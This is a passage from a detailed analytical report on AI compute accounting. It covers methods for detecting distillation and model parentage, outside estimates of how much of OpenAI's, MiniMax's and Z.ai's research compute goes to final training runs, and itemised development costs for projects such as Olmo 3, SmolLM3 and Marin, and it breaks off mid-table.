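| Teacher | Students | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher named, calibrated on students of the same teacher and others | Wrong teacher named, calibrated only on other teachers' students |
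| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (published models) | 7 | 6 | 0 | not tested |

The threshold is the weak point, because the value that worked best for the 19 home-made students gave the right answer in 85.5% of their cases but only 53.6% of cases for the published models, barely better than a coin toss. An inspector who suspects an unfamiliar teacher faces the conditions in the last column. Every negative case was also a distilled model whose real teacher was missing from the candidates, so the counts can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate for models that had no teacher.

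The method's accuracy also depends on the choice of reference model. For one student taught by GPT-OSS-120B, switching from an instruction-tuned reference to the base model of the same family cut accuracy from 100% to zero. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the method never identified it as the teacher. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method may fail for some of the most capable teachers.

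Results for models with an undisclosed history are tentative. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with its own preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, which fits the dates because R1 came out between the preview and the final version. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also frequently used unusual Unicode characters, a behavior associated with o1. (One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work.) For OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, the researchers had no good reference and used GPT-2 XL. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which might mean that OpenAI used them or that all of these models share ancestors. Rawat and colleagues call the results preliminary.

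Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, use a different method that gives an explicit false-positive rate. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning of a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and 50 copies on reference answers written without the teacher. These "shadow models" indicate how distilled and independent models would behave on 500 test questions. The test combines the evidence from all the questions and counts how many independent shadows resemble the teacher as closely as the suspect does. It detected every distilled suspect at a false-positive rate of about 2%, the lowest that 50 shadows can establish. Tests on single questions detected fewer than 10% of true cases at a 5% false-positive rate.

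Chen and Du tested under favorable conditions. They assumed that the teacher's owner has logs of the suspect's queries and can test on those same questions, and that the suspect was trained the same way as the shadow models. None of the independent models had learned from a different teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would wrongly flag one that had. Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakened the evidence, although the test still flagged the suspects at the 5% level. For a frontier model, an auditor would have to fine-tune dozens of very large shadow models.

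Other methods need less access or more preparation:

- Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, use only the student's weights and paid access to the teacher, which is close to an inspector's situation. But they tested image classifiers and image generators, not language models.
- *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test for models that handle both images and text. At a 1% false-positive rate, changes in sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, weakened it more than anything else tried.
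- *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a mark that a teacher's owner adds to its outputs in advance by slightly shifting the probabilities of words. A student trained on them picks up the mark. This is no use for a teacher whose owner didn't prepare, or for one that belongs to the developer under inspection.

### Finding the parent

A developer can also continue training from another model's weights. This should leave a stronger trace than copying text, because the new model begins as an exact copy of its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests for this by checking whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. The test only requires querying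 the models.

In *Models don't have passports* (2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights. Cisco measures the similarity of two models by comparing their weights, and VAIL by comparing their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours in a catalogue.

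| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both measures put the groups in the order that NVIDIA's documents would suggest, but the excess is an average across models, so a Qwen share of 21% against 12% would not establish the origin of any single model. In the middle row, the weights of models built on NVIDIA's own weights look no closer to Qwen's than average, yet the models behave more like Qwen than average. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which would explain the difference. But the group has only about ten models, and Chang and colleagues warn that shared data, tokenizers or training goals can also make models similar.

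These methods suit a model with one parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that they do not yet handle merged models, in which a developer averages the weights of several finished ones. They also cannot measure how much each parent contributed, or reliably trace a model whose developer tries to hide its origin. Parentage accounted for only 28 of the 1,654 dependencies that ModSleuth verified, compared with 350 in which a model or dataset helped to generate, filter or otherwise process training data.

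### GLM-5 and MiniMax

A model sometimes identifies itself as another model, possibly because it was distilled from that model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu mention this as "very weak evidence" that Z.ai distilled models from leading companies. GLM-5 could also have picked up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text now on the web, without anyone at Z.ai having queried Claude.

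Models from companies that nobody suspects of distillation also misidentify themselves. ZenMux, a company that sells access to many models, reports in its *Data Explorer* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly in only 67.3% of its answers in simplified Chinese and claimed to be DeepSeek in 2.6% of answers across all languages. A wrong name therefore doesn't prove distillation, and a correct name is weak evidence against it because a developer can teach a model its name during post-training.

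The evidence about MiniMax, another Chinese company, is much stronger and does not come from weights. Anthropic reports that MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to generate over 13 million exchanges with Claude, focused on programming and tool use. Anthropic traced the accounts through request metadata and infrastructure, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic is a competitor that argues in the same post for restricting chip exports to China. It is also unclear from the logs how much of what MiniMax collected ended up in a model's training data. Still, Anthropic could identify the campaign before MiniMax had released the model in question, when there were no weights to test.

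### From a trace to a FLOP count

A trace of a teacher shows that the developer used the teacher's text, but not how much of it. Rawat and colleagues saved a student's weights at intervals during training and could identify the teacher after just 32 examples. The strength of the trace doesn't reveal the quantity of text either, because it depends more on the teacher. Nearly all their students had learned from about a thousand examples each, yet the gap in scores was large for GPT-OSS-120B's students and almost always too small to detect for Llama's. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring quantity. It describes a way to tell whether a particular question was in the distillation data, based on distilled models' tendency to be nearly certain of each next token when answering such questions. But the tester must already have the right questions to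 try.

The teacher's own training compute is even harder to infer from the student's weights, for the same reason as the ablation compute. It affects the student only through the text the teacher writes. If one company used 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher and another used 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher that writes the same answers, their students would be indistinguishable.

The compute becomes countable if the tester can name the teacher and the teacher's developer has documented its training. One of the seven published models that Rawat and colleagues tested was s1.1-32B, which learned from roughly a thousand of DeepSeek-R1's answers. R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3 and started from V3's base model, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's answers to questions of this sort average about 5,100 words, so a thousand of them come to perhaps 7 million tokens. Generating these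 took about

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 7 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The teacher's pre-training took more than six million times as much compute. The student's lineage compute therefore depends almost entirely on how much of R1's training one counts, which cannot be determined from the weights.

MiniMax's teacher is known to be Claude, but Claude's training is not documented, so outsiders can only estimate how much compute it took. Anthropic could add up the compute it used to serve the 13 million exchanges. If they averaged 2,000 tokens and Claude used a trillion active parameters, both guesses, the total would be about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, ignoring the compute for reading the prompts. If a developer's teacher is a private model that nobody else can query, a tester has no answers from it to score and can at best find that none of the known candidates fits.

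## How much of a company's research compute goes to final runs?

Released weights can't show how much a developer spent on experiments, but its accounts sometimes show its total spending on research compute. An outsider who also estimates the cost of the developer's final runs can then calculate their share of that total. Denain and Wu estimate this share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

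These shares are all outside estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai stated their research spending, OpenAI's spending figure comes from leaked documents, and Epoch AI modelled the cost of all three companies' final runs. The table's dollar figures for final runs are the shares multiplied by the spending.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
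| Research compute spending | About $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Basis for the spending | Leaked, plus an assumption | Company-stated | Company-stated |
| Models counted, by release date | April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Final runs (modelled) | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

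### From accounts to shares

The first step is to find each company's research spending. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed financial documents when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. These did not cover all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the most recent year available for each company. They converted Z.ai's figures from yuan at 7.2 to the dollar.

OpenAI had published no such documents, so Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information and The New York Times about papers that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The papers listed $3 billion for that year's training compute and $1.8 billion for the compute used to serve users. They also listed $1 billion of research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so a $1 billion charge in one year can represent a larger amount of actual spending. Epoch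 AI assumed a two-year schedule and counted $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

The second step is to decide which models the money paid for. A company trains a model some months before releasing it, so Epoch AI matched each spending period with the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later.

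Denain and Wu next estimated the compute of each final run in FLOP, taking most of the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from Epoch AI's database. Where a developer disclosed too little, they used a range. OpenAI disclosed very little, so the ranges for its models are wide. Epoch AI assumed 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 for the video generator Sora Turbo. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, it assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as their base models.

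Denain and Wu then converted FLOP to dollars with the formulas for chip speed, utilisation and hourly price. They assumed H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, except for MiniMax-M2, where they used the 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10^15 because its developers trained it with 8-bit numbers.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 50,000 rounds, Denain and Wu drew a utilisation, a price and a value for each unknown FLOP count, then added up the cost of the final runs. The median total is their estimate, and the spread of the totals shows the uncertainty. Within each round, they used one price for all models and one utilisation for all pre-training, because they think these depend mostly on the market and the period. If they had drawn new values for each model, high and low draws would have partly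 cancelled out, and the total would have looked more certain than it is.

### Testing the Chinese estimates

Uncertainty in price and utilisation makes the shares uncertain by about a factor of 2 in either direction. This follows from the assumed ranges of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for price and 0.15 to 0.35 for utilisation, if each covers the middle 80% of a log-normal distribution, as Denain and Wu assume. Their estimate for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models has a similar spread, with a median of 12.2% and a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. For Z.ai's 12.3%, the same factor would give a range of about 6% to 25%.

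MiniMax's higher share depends on Hailuo. The company disclosed too little about Hailuo 02 for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training products that matter commercially. But the interval is wide for a company of this size. The 12.2% share for the other models corresponds to about $17 million, so the total share would be 16% if Hailuo's final run cost $5 million and 48% if it cost $51 million.

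Without Hailuo, MiniMax's final-run share matches Z.ai's, but this comparison understates MiniMax's share. It excludes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments in the research total, so Denain and Wu call the result a lower bound. If Hailuo's share of MiniMax's research compute equaled its share of revenue, final runs would account for about 18% of the research compute for the remaining models. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that MiniMax devoted more of its research compute to final runs than Z.ai did.

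The research totals are uncertain, even though they come from listing documents. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI takes $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025 from MiniMax's prospectus. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the quarter before. The two figures can hardly both be right unless they count different items. At the pace of Epoch AI's figure, a full year would cost about $189 million, and MiniMax's final-run share would fall from 22.6% to about 17%.

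Z.ai's figures are also hard to reconcile. The breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the previous half-year. Spending would then have risen more than fivefold between the two periods. A young company could increase its spending that fast, but if Z.ai spent more than $33 million in the earlier half-year, the final runs' share was lower than 12.3%.

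Z.ai's total also omits some compute, since it includes the fees the company paid outside providers for research but not the chips it owns. Including those chips would lower the final runs' share too, though probably not by much. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, some of the largest purchases by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) in 2022 and 2023 were from suppliers of computing hardware, but by 2025 its top five suppliers were all cloud providers. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, so its total doesn't have this omission.

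Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for it, and it is unclear which one produced the published shares. The geometric midpoint is about 0.03 for the range in their appendix and 0.10 for the range in the body of the article, so the appendix range makes reinforcement learning roughly three times as expensive. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a final run's FLOP, switching to the appendix range raises the cost of the whole run by 5%. At 10% of the FLOP, it raises the cost by 44%.

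### Testing the OpenAI estimate

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. Epoch AI based its range for the size of the model's training cluster partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoints of its ranges for cluster size, training duration and price are about 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12 per H100-hour. Together these give a cost of about $390 million, or four fifths of the $480 million for all the final runs.

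Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives two rougher cost figures for the GPT-4.5 run. The main text uses $200 million as an illustration, while a note puts the expected cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost to train. OpenAI's final runs would together account for about 6% of its research compute if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, and about 12% if it cost $500 million.

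The estimate of OpenAI's research total depends on a guess about how a $1 billion charge was amortised. If the charge came from a four-year schedule, OpenAI spent $4 billion on that item instead of $2 billion, and the final runs' share was 7%. If the charge was one year's spending, the share was 12%. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. As a rough check, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and lost a lot of money, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion.

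Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the final runs may be too low. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 214,000 over 2024, or 1.9 billion chip-hours. Dividing OpenAI's total compute spending of $6.8 billion by this gives about $3.60 per chip-hour.

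Comparing chip-hours directly avoids the problem. At $2.12 an hour, OpenAI's final runs took about 230 million chip-hours. All research accounted for $5 billion of the $6.8 billion, or about 1.4 billion chip-hours, so the final runs' share was around 16%. The capacity estimates have wide error margins and the fleet may not have grown steadily, so 16% is no more reliable than 9.6%. But it suggests the true share could be well above 10%.

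The estimate for a single year is also sensitive to release dates, because there are so few large runs. GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in late February 2025. If the release had slipped by little more than a month, GPT-4.5 would have fallen outside the release window and the estimated share would have dropped to about 2%, even though OpenAI would have spent the same money in 2024.

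### Models that customers use but the public does not

All three estimates omit models that a company trained and served directly to customers without a public release. They count the final runs of those models as other research, so their final-run shares are too low. Denain and Wu expect the effect to be small, because the companies probably released their largest models, or built the private ones by adding a little training to the same base models. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

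Compute used to train a model that nobody outside the company ever used does not count as final-run compute. A company that trains a very large model only to help train smaller ones would therefore have a low final-run share even if it ran few experiments.

### Do the errors change the conclusion?

The claim that final runs took a minority of research spending is much less likely to be wrong than any of the three percentages. To reach half of research compute, Z.ai's final runs would have to cost four times as much as estimated, and OpenAI's five times as much. None of the adjustments above is nearly that large. MiniMax could approach half, but only if Hailuo 02 was near the top of its estimated range.

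The same claim about FLOP also requires an assumption about chip utilisation. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is higher than their share of the money. For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's research FLOP, their utilisation would have to be more than nine times that of the rest of its research compute. For MiniMax, 3.4 times would be enough. It is therefore conceivable that final runs make up most of MiniMax's research FLOP, but very unlikely that they make up most of OpenAI's.

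These figures are for whole companies rather than individual models. OpenAI's 2024 research budget covered several products, basic research and work on models released later, so the 9.6% is not the share of GPT-4.5's own development compute that went to its final run. Accounts of single projects are better evidence for that share.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Final-run compute can fall while research compute rises. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, although every earlier generation of GPT had used far more than the one before. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

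This is because developers learned to use reinforcement learning productively on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

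OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken many more experiments. Testing post-training on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to generate so many answers. OpenAI was also short of suitable training data and under pressure from competitors, especially in programming. Epoch AI thinks the company therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as its time and experimental compute allowed. If so, the experiments helped make the smaller final run possible, and judging OpenAI's effort by the final run alone would have suggested a decline.

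OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the fall in final-run compute between them is an estimate. The $9 billion is a projection that The Information reported, and it covers the whole company. Epoch AI infers from it that GPT-5 probably took more total development compute than GPT-4.5, but no source gives a total for either model.

In September 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that the 2025 compute had gone about equally to research and to serving users. This implies that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, close to the earlier projection. This estimate and the projection both rely on press reports, so they may not be independent.

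This case shows why a company's share shouldn't be treated as constant. If research compute nearly doubles while the largest final run shrinks, the share may fall by more than half, depending on how much compute went into the company's other models. Epoch AI also expected the decline in final-run compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing fast enough that it would soon take up much of the training compute. Tripling post-training again would then nearly triple the compute of the whole run.

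### What Anthropic's listing revealed

The largest disclosure since Denain and Wu's article is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic reports spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that it spent about $5 billion more in the third quarter.

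Anthropic does not state how much of its compute spending went to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates it by subtraction. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. For the first half of 2025, the remainder was at least $1.20 billion, or about 52%.

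This total is broader than the research compute in Denain and Wu's method, since employees may use Claude for work unrelated to developing models. The final runs are a bigger gap, because Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the compute among training, research and serving. An outsider would have to model the cost of its final runs with even less information than for the Chinese companies, which publish technical details of many of their models.

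The filing helps to test an earlier leak. Epoch AI used reports in The Information that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and inferred another $2.7 billion for serving users from the reported profit margin, for a total of $6.8 billion. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a total of $7.3 billion from the prospectus. The estimate was about 7% too low, so it was a fair guide to the size of the budget, but the split between training and serving remains unconfirmed.

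The table lists research spending for which Epoch AI has not published a matching final-run share.

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | Leaked projection |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Leaked, reported near the end of the year |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use | Company total and serving costs, less an outside estimate for free access |
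| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | Company-stated |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | Company-stated |

Outsiders know even less about a company when they have only a figure for its total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 551,000 to 700,000. This total includes research, training and serving users. Estimating final-run compute from it requires knowing the share used for research, and then the share of research compute used for final runs. The first share varies a lot. By Epoch AI's figures, research took about 95% of the compute spending at Z.ai in early 2025 and 79% at MiniMax, but only around half of OpenAI's compute that year.

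OpenAI may eventually have to publish more, because it has filed confidentially for its own listing, which The Business Times expects next year at the earliest. Even a full prospectus might not show what share of research compute goes to final runs, since Anthropic's gives a total for compute but no figure for final runs.

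## How much compute do documented model projects spend outside the final run?

In published accounts of single projects, compute outside the final run ranges from about one-sixth to more than five times the compute of the final run. Olmo 3 has the highest figure and the most complete account. The other accounts leave out some kinds of work, so the true figures for those projects are higher.

Few developers report how much compute their experiments used. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers had disclosed about energy use. Meta reported the electricity used by the final runs of its Llama models, assuming that every GPU drew full power throughout. Google gave a single emissions total for pre-training its Gemma models. An earlier study of BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, also estimated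 the emissions from manufacturing the hardware and the electricity the cluster used while idle.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of dense models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released each size in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons before answering.

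Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole model family on Ai2's cluster of H100s. The final runs took 1.49 million, or 18%. The other 6.85 million went to development, including searches for good settings, ablations, failed runs and experiments with data mixtures.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development hours per final-run hour |
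| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 13 |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 4.6 |

Mid-training continues training the base model on a small, carefully chosen data mixture, here 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics and code. The final mid-training runs used little compute, but Ai2 used 2.4 million GPU-hours deciding what to put in the mixture and how to train on it, 1.6 times as much as all the final runs together. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

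Ai2 fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model with four learning rates in parallel because theory gives little guidance on post-training settings. Each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and the four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Ai2 merged two of the four resulting models and dropped the others, so about half of those GPU-hours contributed to the released weights.

Ai2 kept many of its experiments small. For pre-training experiments, it chose tests that work on models with up to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens. An experiment at that upper limit takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues say that Ai2 developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. Development can therefore take most of a project's compute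 even if little of it happens at full size.

The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude synthetic data generation, for which Ai2 used another 4.87 million on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Frontier's AMD chips are slower than H100s and drew about a third of the power, so the two figures can't be meaningfully added. Emissions are easier to compare. Morrison and colleagues estimate 647 tonnes of CO2 for the final runs, 675 for data generation and 2,757 for development. They used the same carbon intensity for all three, so the ratios also hold for energy. With data generation included, the final runs account for about 16% of total emissions and energy.

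Olmo 3's lineage compute was roughly double its final-run compute when measured in energy, because data generation used about as much energy as the final runs. This estimate excludes the training of any outside models that generated the data.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Development probably accounts for a smaller share of total FLOP than of total GPU-hours, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in efficiency but draw the opposite conclusion.

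Reinforcement learning has especially low utilisation. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, one group of GPUs generated answers and another adjusted the weights. The second group processed about 18.7 billion tokens in 27,400 GPU-hours and spent about three quarters of its time waiting for answers. By the 6 × rule, it performed 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 4% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. Generation took another 68,500 GPU-hours. If it produced about the same number of tokens, utilisation for the whole stage was about 1.4%, near the bottom of Denain and Wu's lower range.

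Development still accounts for 80% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours when the inefficient reinforcement learning hours are excluded. It would make up less than half of the remaining FLOP only if its runs achieved less than a quarter of the final runs' utilisation. The power measurements suggest a much smaller gap in utilisation, since the GPUs drew only about 8% less power per hour in development than in the final runs. But power is an imperfect guide, because a chip can draw nearly full power while generating text at low utilisation.

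### The earlier OLMo models

The 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues covers Ai2's models from the first OLMo to OLMo 2, which range from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. Ai2's 813 development runs used 459 MWh of electricity and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development took about half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. About 70% of the environmental impact of development came from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

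Six of the models the study lists under final runs were internal experiments that Ai2 never released. Together they used 84 MWh. Counting them as development raises the share of energy used outside final runs from 33% to 40%, or 0.66 MWh for every MWh used in the final runs of released models.

The study's GPU-hours give a different share, but they are hard to reconcile with its energy figures. It reports 1.65 million GPU-hours in total and 680,000 for development, which leaves 970,000 for the final runs. For the final runs to use 913 MWh in that time, each GPU would have had to draw 940 watts, including data centre overhead. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the 20% overhead that the study assumes for its main cluster. The total probably omits some final-run hours, perhaps those of a model that Ai2 trained on another supercomputer, LUMI. The energy figures are therefore the better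 basis for a ratio.

Development's share of total compute rose from about a third in the earlier study to 82% in the Olmo 3 paper. In the Olmo 3 paper, Morrison and colleagues put the earlier share at about 50%, but that figure was the ratio of development compute to final-training compute, so the increase was larger than they say.

They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages. A project that only pre-trains a model has one main cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 had at least six. This can't be the whole explanation, because development also grew within pre-training. Olmo 3 used 2.2 hours of pre-training development for every hour of final pre-training, while the earlier models used well under one unit of development energy per unit of final-training energy. Even without Olmo 3's fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, development accounts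 for 79% of the remaining GPU-hours.

### SmolLM3 and Marin

Hugging Face's account of SmolLM3 gives a much lower share. Hugging Face itemises the 161,280 GPU-hours that it spent around the main run of 276,480:

| Work outside the main run | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |

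The work outside the main run took 37% of the total. Hugging Face's text gives 20 days for the pre-training ablations instead of 15, which would raise the share to 40%.

The restart hours seem to include training on a trillion tokens that the team later discarded, because the main run needed about 25,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and three days on 384 GPUs come to 27,648. The team's standard ablation took about 288 GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 26%, higher than the main run's 20% or so including downtime.

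The SmolLM3 account covers pre-training and the ablations for mid-training, but not the trials for post-training. Olmo 3's post-training stages took 11 to 34 hours of development for every hour of final run. If SmolLM3's post-training needed comparable experimentation, the project spent more than 37% of its total compute outside the final run.

Marin, an open project at Stanford, publishes its experiments as it runs them. Its 32-billion-parameter base model trained on 6.44 trillion tokens. After 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss began to spike sharply enough to threaten the run. The team tried several fixes, including a different optimizer, then changed part of the model's design and continued from the existing weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the first 2.7 trillion tokens of training still contributed to the released model.

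Most of the wasted compute came from the first attempt at the last phase of training, in which the team gradually lowered the learning rate and added better data. The data accidentally included questions from a mathematics benchmark, and poor shuffling grouped similar documents together. The team went back to the checkpoint from before this phase and ran it again with both problems fixed, discarding 1.07 trillion tokens of training. Together with the short failed repairs, the waste came to about 1.09 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 17% of the compute of the run that produced the released weights.

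This 17% counts only the discarded parts of the main run. It omits the smaller experiments and the earlier trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters, which Marin mentions without giving their compute. It also omits the project's 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model mostly reused its recipe. Marin reports training the smaller model on 12.75 trillion tokens in a single run, or about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting all of that towards the larger model's development would raise the compute outside its final run to two thirds of the final run's. But Marin released the smaller model too, so part of that compute arguably shouldn't count towards the larger one.

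### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure for the cost of DeepSeek-V3, often quoted as "under $6 million", covers only the final run. The exact amount is $5.576 million, or $2 for each of the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours. It leaves out failed runs and teacher models, and DeepSeek's technical report states that it also excludes earlier research and ablation experiments.

Casper and colleagues use the $5.6 million figure as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting. They argue that DeepSeek-V3 relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the figure leaves out the cost of training R1. The figure does exclude the training specific to R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so the $5.6 million already includes R1's pre-training.

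How much teacher compute is missing depends on which model the teacher was, and DeepSeek's report refers only to the "DeepSeek-R1 series". If the teacher was an early version of R1 built on V3's base model, the missing compute is mainly from its reinforcement learning. If it was an older reasoning model built on a different base, the missing compute also includes that base model's pre-training.

Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure as an example of how developers usually report costs. For Olmo 3, they instead report the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter Think model, which was 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 an hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The figure is slightly broader than DeepSeek's because it includes parallel post-training runs, time lost to crashes and the evaluation of checkpoints, but it leaves out the work on the recipe.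 At the same price, all 8.34 million GPU-hours in Morrison and colleagues' account, which covers every model in the family, would cost $16.7 million, about six times as much.

### Comparing the projects

The table gives the ratio of compute used outside the final run to compute used in it. The accounts use different units, but these cancel in the ratio. Tokens are a fair substitute for FLOP in Marin's case because the discarded and retained training used models of the same size.

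| Project | Final run | Outside the final run | Ratio of outside to final | Final run's share | Not counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
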